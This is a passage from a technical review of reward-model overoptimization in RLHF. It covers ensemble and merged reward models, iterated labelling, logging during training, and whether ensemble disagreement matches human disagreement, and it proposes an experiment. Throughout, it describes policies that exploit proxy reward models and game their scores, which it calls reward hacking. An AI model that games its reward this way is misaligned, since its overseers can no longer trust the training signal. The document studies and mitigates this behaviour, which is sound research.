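The comparison favours the method that uses less compute, because its estimate came from the same reward model that trained the policy. The disagreement among the 3-billion-parameter models came from scoring a policy that had exploited a different model. Also, anything that rises steadily during training, including response length, will correlate with the gap.

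The estimate also has a weakness, because it counts which features the training responses had, not which ones differed within a pair. If every training response had headings, headings would count as familiar under M, even though no comparison would have shown whether people prefer answers with them.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses dropout to decide which differences between scores to ignore. The method scores each response several times, groups responses whose scores are probably close, and gives every response in a group the same reward. Two correct answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" should then tie, even if their original scores differed slightly.

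They report that, in tests of instruction following and mathematics, training on grouped rewards was often much better than training on the raw scores and never significantly worse. In a simulated case where the reward also included an irrelevant style preference, grouping kept the policy from doing worse at its main task to satisfy that preference. This is good evidence that small margins can mislead a policy. But the dropout passes share all of the model's weights, so a wide margin in favour of lists could remain after grouping.

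### Which older findings hold up

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supports Gao and colleagues' basic result that performance can level off or decline with more optimization. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The paper's own scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and remained accurate with noisy labels and under two policy optimization methods.

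Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, saw the same collapse with single reward models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They proposed copying parts of a reward model into eight "experts", training them, then averaging their weights into one model that needs no extra compute to run. In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the best merged versions generally reached higher gold scores than four-member ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. These versions' scores still declined after a peak, though much less than a single model's.

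However, these reward models were weak. On a test of helpfulness, the 1.1-billion-parameter single model was right 44.6% of the time, the ensembles about 55%, and the best averaged model 57.6%. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the others, so it may have missed errors they shared.

A more direct remedy is to collect new labels as the policy changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote responses to 1,000 prompts, a gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and policy. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and the method worked best when each reward model trained on the labels from all rounds so far. But most gains tapered off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every design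 they tested.

Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had overoptimized. The models were small, with 410 million parameters for the policy and at most 160 million for the proxies. The gold model again gave a definite answer to every comparison.

The evidence that reward falls under heavy optimization is therefore strong, and it now covers newer and somewhat larger reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues' finding about pretraining seeds has less support. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Fu and Xue pretrained several versions of a model, so their results can't show whether separate pretraining still helps as much.

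### What to log during a run

Before training starts, set aside a few hundred prompts and save the starting policy's responses to them. Keep at least one reward model out of the training score, preferably one built on a different pretrained model. Then record four things at each checkpoint:

| What to log | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Member scores | Each member's score for the new response minus its score for the saved response to the same prompt | Scores rise for the members used in training but not for the one held out |
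| Rank correlation | How similarly each pair of members ranks a mixture of new and saved responses | The correlation falls even though the mixture still varies widely in quality |
| Output statistics | Length, share of answers with lists, copying, use of numbers, refusals | A value moves far outside its range in the preference data |
| Human labels | Several people choose between the new and saved responses | People choose the new response much less often than the members predict |

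Subtracting the saved response's score removes the arbitrary constant in each ensemble member's scores. Including saved responses in the ranking also helps when the policy's outputs have become too similar to rank.

Statistics on the policy's outputs, such as average response length, can reveal errors that the ensemble members share and that don't show up in their scores, but only if someone measures the right feature. Reading a random sample of responses at each checkpoint helps find new features to measure. A large shift isn't proof of an error, since people might prefer longer answers, so it should prompt a request for human labels.

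Each checkpoint should have human labels for about 400 pairs, from which excess confidence can be calculated as in the tests on unfamiliar inputs. A large excess means the ensemble is too confident about the policy's current outputs, even if its members agree.

At least half of these pairs should be a random sample. If people label only responses the members disagree on, they will rarely see the errors that all the members share. The remaining pairs can come from the responses with the most disagreement or the most unusual statistics, and the developer should report the results for these pairs separately. The developer can train the next reward model on all the new labels except a portion kept back to test it.

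## Checking whether ensemble disagreement matches human disagreement

Evidence from related systems suggests that ensemble disagreement matches human disagreement only weakly. If the match were strong, developers who log ensemble disagreement during training could use it to find contested answers cheaply, since scoring a response with ten reward models costs much less than showing it to 25 people.

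### Four combinations of people and models

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, sort images by whether people agree on the label and whether a group of image classifiers agrees. The same four combinations exist for pairs of responses. This table uses made-up percentages for an ensemble with three members:

| Response A or response B | People who prefer A | Members' predictions for A | Combination |
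|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" or "Lyon" as the capital of France | 99% | 97%, 98%, 98% | Both agree |
| A Welsh poem or random Welsh words, after training only on English | 98% | 25%, 60%, 90% | People agree, models disagree |
| 356 words or 53 words of advice about necklaces | 50% | 80%, 80%, 81% | People divided, models agree |
| The only kidney for a younger patient or for one who has waited longer | 50% | 20%, 55%, 90% | Both divided |

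With the Welsh responses, the developer gets a warning but may misread it as a sign of controversy. The necklace pair is worse because the members' scores contain no warning.

The members can agree on a contested pair and be right, as they would be if all three predicted 50% for the necklace answers. With unlimited data, the members of an ensemble would ideally agree about how people split on every contested pair, and the human disagreement would appear only as predictions close to 50%. Any match between ensemble disagreement and human disagreement therefore has to come from the limits of real data and training.

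### Reasons for and against a match

Ensemble disagreement could match human disagreement because annotators' labels conflict. If each member trains on a different random sample of the comparisons and nearly every annotator prefers response A, nearly every label in every sample favours A. If annotators split evenly, one sample may contain 56% of labels for A and another 45%, so the members learn different margins. Contested requests may also be unusual. Few people ask a chatbot who should get a kidney, so the members have little data on the question and will probably extrapolate differently.

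However, many ensembles give every member the same labels and vary only the random seed. Those members tend to learn the same average judgment, including any shared preference for long answers or lists. If the developer trains on majority labels, the data no longer contain any record of dissent. The members also disagree wherever comparisons are missing, even when people would find the choice obvious, as with the Welsh poem.

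### Why the scale of measurement matters

Even the first argument holds only on one scale. The following is a new calculation from standard sampling formulas, not a result from any of the studies. Suppose each member sees its own sample of n labels for one kind of pair, and a share p of people prefer A. The members' estimates of p then vary with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and their margins vary with a standard error of about

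1/√(n × p(1 − p))

With 100 labels per member, the two formulas give opposite trends:

| Share of people who prefer A | Standard error of the predicted probability | Standard error of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.043 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.030 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.022 | 0.46 |

The trends differ because a given change in probability changes the margin more near certainty. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the margin, while going from 90% to 93% adds 0.39. So the same ensemble disagrees more about the evenly split pair if the developer compares probabilities, but less if the developer compares scores. Penalties such as the mean minus the variance use scores, so on this calculation they would penalize near-unanimous pairs more than contested ones.

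The number of labels can easily outweigh both effects. A pair with 36 labels, 90% of them favoring one response, has a standard error of 0.05 in its predicted probability, the same as an evenly split pair with 100 labels. Label counts in a preference dataset can vary far more than that, from thousands of comparisons on a common kind of request to none on a rare one.

Comparing probabilities also hides disagreement about wide margins. Ensemble disagreement could then correlate with human disagreement only because the average prediction is closer to 50% on contested pairs. A study should check whether disagreement among the members adds information beyond their average prediction.

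### Evidence from image classifiers

Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained classifiers from three model families and tested them on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. About 51 people had labelled each picture. They measured human disagreement by the entropy of the people's votes, and measured classifier disagreement the same way, treating each classifier as one voter. The rank correlation between human and classifier disagreement was 0.315.

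| | All eight models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 3,310 images | 255 images |
| People not unanimous | 5,044 images | 1,391 images |

The models all agreed on 83.5% of the images. They agreed on 93% of the images where people were unanimous and on 78% of the rest, so agreement among the models is weak evidence of whether people agree.

However, the counts exaggerate the problem, because a single dissenter among 51 people is enough to make an image "not unanimous". If each person mislabelled 2% of the images at random, only 36% would get a unanimous vote, the share Singh and Pakrashi observed. Most of the models chose the correct label for all but 8 of the 5,044 images on which only people disagreed, so many of the 5,044 are probably clear pictures that somebody labelled carelessly. Carelessness doesn't explain every disagreement, since people tended to confuse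 similar animals, such as deer and horses. The correlation is better evidence because it takes the size of the split into account.

The match was closer on FER+, a set of face images that up to ten people had each labeled with one of eight emotions, where the correlation was 0.421. All eight models agreed on 81% of the faces where people were unanimous and 47% of the rest. Singh and Pakrashi point out that the FER+ training labels came from a majority vote of several annotators, unlike those for CIFAR-10H. But the models were also less accurate on faces, which made disagreement more likely, so the source of the labels may not explain the closer match.

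On both datasets, the average uncertainty of the eight individual models correlated with human disagreement more strongly than the differences between the models did. A model's uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities it gives to the labels. The correlation was 0.363 on CIFAR-10H and 0.572 on FER+. For a reward model ensemble, the equivalent measure is how close each member's prediction is to 50%. This may not help with ordinary reward models, whose margins on contested pairs were about as wide as on agreed ones.

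### Evidence from language model judges

A language model that rates a response from 1 to 9 gives a probability to each rating before it produces one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests whether the spread of these probabilities matches the spread of human judgments, using 961 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that people had compared. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rank correlation between the two spreads was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the prompt. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the judge scored the responses and about zero when it ranked them directly.

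They also had the judges rate 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2. GPT-4o's spread correlated with human disagreement at 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, but at about zero for complexity and verbosity. There was no correlation on a version of the dataset with direct preferences, but both judges favored one position so strongly that this result is weak evidence.

The spread also depends on how the developer writes the prompt. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before scoring an MT-Bench response, its average spread fell from 0.116 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human judgments were the same in both cases, so a narrow spread after a long explanation is poor evidence that people agree.

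A developer could ask a model to predict how people would split, instead of measuring the model's uncertainty. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, prompted models to predict the share of annotators who would give an item a positive label, then compared the variance implied by each prediction with the variance of the real labels. Across types of model and prompt, the correlation averaged between 0.36 and 0.42 on hate speech, but only 0.10 to 0.18 on HelpSteer2 preferences, where no individual result exceeded 0.23.

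Ni and colleagues thought reasoning might help, because a model could go through several points of view before answering. It did help ordinary chat models. But models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, did worse where people were closely divided, and beat comparable chat models in only 18% of 50 matched settings. The researchers read 40 examples where the two types gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way. This suggests that training on single right answers caused the problem, not the reasoning itself. Newer reasoning models may do better.

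The errors were also large. On the closely divided HelpSteer2 items, every type of model was off by at least 20 percentage points on average. Always predicting 50% would have been off by at most 17 points, because the minority on each of these items was between a third and a half of the annotators.

Two small language models trained on human labels were off by only 9 and 11 points. But on a random sample of HelpSteer2, their predictions had almost no correlation with the real variance (0.003 and 0.020). Their errors may have been small because they predicted a nearly even split for most pairs.

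### How noisy labels hide a correlation

These correlations probably understate the true ones, because a few annotators give only a rough measure of how much a population disagrees. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between items and not from chance. The observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

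If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.4 for human disagreement and 0.8 for ensemble disagreement, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28. A researcher could easily dismiss the relationship as weak.

The reliability of the human measure depends on the number of annotators. The next table assumes that every level of support from 0% to 100% is equally common, that nobody declares a tie, and that ensemble disagreement has a reliability of 0.8:

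| Annotators per pair | Reliability of measured human disagreement | Observed correlation when the true one is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Measuring human disagreement with a reliability of 0.4 takes about six annotators per item. The 961 MT-Bench pairs had about 2.6 judgments each, which would give a reliability of about 0.15. At that reliability, GPT-4o's correlations of around 0.24 could reflect a true correlation of about 0.6. The MT-Bench result is therefore weak evidence that a judge's uncertainty fails to track human disagreement.

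### A test with 100 annotators per item

Noise in the human labels can't explain the low correlations in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025), because the paper used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences. They decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If a woman is holding an umbrella, for example, some people will conclude that it is raining and others will not.

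The researchers tested two pools of classifiers. One had 24 small models of different sizes, all trained on the same data. The other had 25 classifiers, which the researchers made by training five larger language models on five separate parts of the data. They counted each classifier's preferred label as a vote and compared the entropy of these votes with the entropy of the human votes. They also measured the average uncertainty within each classifier's own predictions. ChaosNLI takes its sentences from two collections, SNLI and MNLI, and these are the rank correlations with human disagreement:

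| Measure | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 24 small models: disagreement between models | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 24 small models: uncertainty within each model | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 25 larger classifiers: disagreement between models | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 25 larger classifiers: uncertainty within each model | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Because the study had 100 annotators, correcting for noise in the human measure would barely change these figures. The study is therefore the strongest evidence here that disagreement between models is a poor predictor of disagreement between people.

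The second pool's classifiers came from different pretrained models and different training data, which should make shared errors less common. The correlation was higher than the small models' on MNLI but lower on SNLI, so greater variety didn't consistently improve it.

Mickus and colleagues note that they didn't tune each classifier for its task, and that more accurate models might match people better. Judging whether one sentence implies another also differs from choosing the better answer, where people disagree mostly about style, so the correlations for reward models could be higher or lower.

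### Models that learn from the disagreement

Models do better when their training data include the disagreement. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained classifiers to predict how each individual annotator would label a post. Their main dataset had 27,665 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by at least three of 18 annotators. One design was an ensemble with a separate model for each annotator, and another was a shared network with a separate output for each.

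The variance of these predicted labels correlated more strongly with the real annotators' variance than did two common measures of a single model's uncertainty, the predicted probability and the variation under dropout. The shared network's correlation was about 0.47. With only about three annotators per post, the observed correlation may be well below the true one.

The shared network was also quick to train, taking 22 minutes, compared with 21 for an ordinary classifier and 158 for the full ensemble. It was slightly better at predicting the majority's label, too. But the method requires a record of who gave each label, and enough labels from each person. In a second dataset, some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 training posts, and the researchers suspected that the network had too few examples to learn those people's views.

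Unlike disagreement in an ordinary ensemble, disagreement in this one about a post is a prediction that the people would disagree. Separate outputs may not be necessary, because a single model that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained to predict the variance directly also reached 0.47.

Mickus and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained classifiers to label sentences as positive, negative or neutral, using the full split among five annotators instead of the majority's label. For the larger models, the correlation between human disagreement and the uncertainty within each model rose from 0.12 to 0.20. The correlation between human disagreement and disagreement between models rose only from 0.15 to 0.16. If each model learns how people split, there is no reason for the models to differ more on contested sentences.

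Distributional reward models can represent disagreement too. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that the distributions from one such model have several peaks more often where human ratings disagree. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) proposes rewarding language models during training for stating confidence that matches the split among annotators. A developer who wants to find contested answers should therefore try to collect individual labels and train on them rather than rely on an ordinary ensemble.

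### An experiment on reward models during optimization

No published study appears to compare a reward model ensemble's disagreement during policy optimization with labels from many people on the same outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues and Coste and colleagues tracked ensembles during training, but didn't compare them with the split among many annotators. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measures how ten reward models vary on RewardBench, which doesn't record how people split on each pair of responses.

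*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) describes a similar gap for language model judges. To separate a judge's ignorance from human disagreement, researchers need items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge and have many labels each. According to Lail, no public dataset has both.

The following experiment would fill the gap for reward models:

1. Train 12 reward models on a dataset with individual annotations, such as MultiPref. Use three different pretrained models and four random seeds for each.
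2. Optimize a policy against one of the reward models, and save the policy at four distances from its starting point, for example at 0, 5, 10 and 20 nats of KL divergence.
3. At each distance, choose 100 prompts and pair the policy's response with the starting policy's response. This gives 400 pairs.
4. Have 25 people judge each pair, with "no difference" and "can't decide" as separate options. Repeat a fifth of the judgments a week or two later to check whether people's choices are stable.
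5. Measure disagreement among the 11 reward models that weren't used in the optimization, once with margins and once with probabilities.
6. Measure how far each pair is from the training data, for example by counting the training comparisons with a similar prompt and a similar difference between the responses.
7. Test whether the ensemble disagrees more about contested pairs than about agreed pairs at the same distance from the training data.

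Without the last two steps, the ensemble could appear to detect contested pairs when it only detects unfamiliar ones. Suppose the ensemble disagrees about 20% of familiar pairs and 70% of unfamiliar ones, whether or not people do, and people disagree about 30% of the familiar pairs and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, perhaps because the optimized policy writes strange answers. If there are equally many pairs of each type, people disagree about 53% of the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees and 38% of the others, only because both kinds of disagreement are more common on unfamiliar pairs.

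The distance measure should come from a model outside the ensemble, so that it doesn't share the members' errors. The analysis should also control for the average margin, because predicted probabilities vary more when they are close to 50%.

With 400 pairs, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so an observed value of 0.15 would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 25 annotators per pair, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.4. The design needs 10,000 judgments and 2,000 repeats, a total of 12,000, which is fewer than the 12,500 comparisons that Jiang and colleagues collected for *Artificial Hivemind*.

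If the correlation remains after controlling for distance, ensemble disagreement would be useful for choosing pairs for people to judge. If it disappears, the disagreement mainly shows where training data are missing. The correlation could also be positive for probabilities and negative for margins, as the sampling calculation predicts. In that case, penalizing the variance of the scores would be a poor way to avoid contested answers. The results at the four distances would show whether any match between ensemble and human disagreement weakens as the policy's outputs become less familiar.

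### What to do in each case

Different combinations of human and model disagreement call for different responses:

| | Reward models agree | Reward models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| People agree | Use the score, but check random samples for shared errors | Collect more labels of this kind or consult a stronger judge |
| People divided | Keep several answers open or ask the user | Withhold the score and collect labels from several people |

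The developer can tell from the ensemble whether its models disagree on a pair (the column), but can reliably tell whether people disagree (the row) only by asking them. Ten people are enough for a first check. If 95% of the population prefers one response, at least nine of the ten will choose it 91% of the time. If the population is evenly split, nine or more will choose the same response only 2% of the time. The developer should also check some randomly chosen pairs, because the ensemble can't flag those on which only people disagree.

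A stronger judge is most useful when people would agree but the reward model lacks data. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) let a reward model score the pairs it is confident about and send the uncertain ones to a language model that can reason but costs more to run. They report that this worked significantly better than sending the same number of random pairs to the judge, and that it also improved training with human feedback.

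This would suit the Welsh poem, provided the judge knows Welsh. It wouldn't help with the necklace answers, because the reward models confidently agree, so the pair would never reach the judge. Even if it did, the judge would probably name a winner, as the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study did on about three-quarters of contested MultiPref pairs. A developer who treated that choice as the correct label would turn an even split into a confident score.

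A developer should collect labels to learn how people judge an item when that is still uncertain, rather than to confirm a disagreement that is already known. Lail's method counts a judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels, adds the real labels, and calculates how informative one more would be. If the prediction counts as five labels, an item with ten real labels has 15 in total, while an item with none has five. Another label is usually more useful for the second item, even if people are more evenly divided on the first.

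Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases, using GPT-5.6-terra as the judge. The estimate of the judge's ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the judge's actual error and at only 0.08 with how unpredictable the die was. The judge's stated confidence was useless for estimating its ignorance, averaging 91 out of 100 when the judge had no information about the die and 15 when it had a detailed description and made almost no error.

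On ChaosNLI, Lail sent a tenth of the items for more labels. Choosing them by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty, which also includes human disagreement. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, too small a difference to show that the more complicated method is better. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with every item, so this test couldn't show whether estimating familiarity helps. Until someone runs a better test, a developer might as well start by collecting labels for the kinds of request that have the fewest.

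If people still disagree after the developer has collected enough labels, the developer can give both answers the same reward. The optimal policy under the usual KL penalty then keeps the two answers in the same proportion as the starting policy did. With best-of-n selection, the system can choose between them at random. For the necklace question, the system could also ask whether the user wants a short answer or a detailed one. If nobody knows yet whether people agree, the developer can leave the prompt out of training until people have judged the responses.

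Penalizing every kind of disagreement is simpler, but it treats contested answers as errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lowers an agent's reward both when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees and when annotators do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests with grid puzzles and simulated robots. The method assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where either kind of disagreement is high. That is reasonable for Singha's simulated annotators, whose ratings were noisy estimates of a single reward, but much less so when half of all users want a short answer and half want a long one.

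The effect on a chatbot could be large. Suppose half of people rate one answer 5 and half rate it 1, while everyone rates a blander answer 3. Both answers average 3, but the first answer's ratings have a variance of 4. A penalty of 0.1 times the variance lowers that answer's score by 0.4. If the policy's KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the starting policy was equally likely to give either answer, the optimized policy gives the bland answer about 55 times as often as the other.

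If the people who rated the answer 1 thought it was dangerous, the developer may want the policy to avoid it. If they only disliked its style, the policy has almost stopped giving an answer that half of people consider excellent. The developer should therefore set separate penalties for human disagreement and ensemble disagreement, and decide whether to penalize human disagreement at all.

Even a penalty on ensemble disagreement alone can steer a policy away from contested answers if the training data rarely cover them. In the kidney example, the members' predictions range from 20% to 90%, so the penalty may favour an evasive reply that they all score about the same. More labels from several people should bring the predictions closer to 50%, which would shrink the penalty and still let the policy give either answer.
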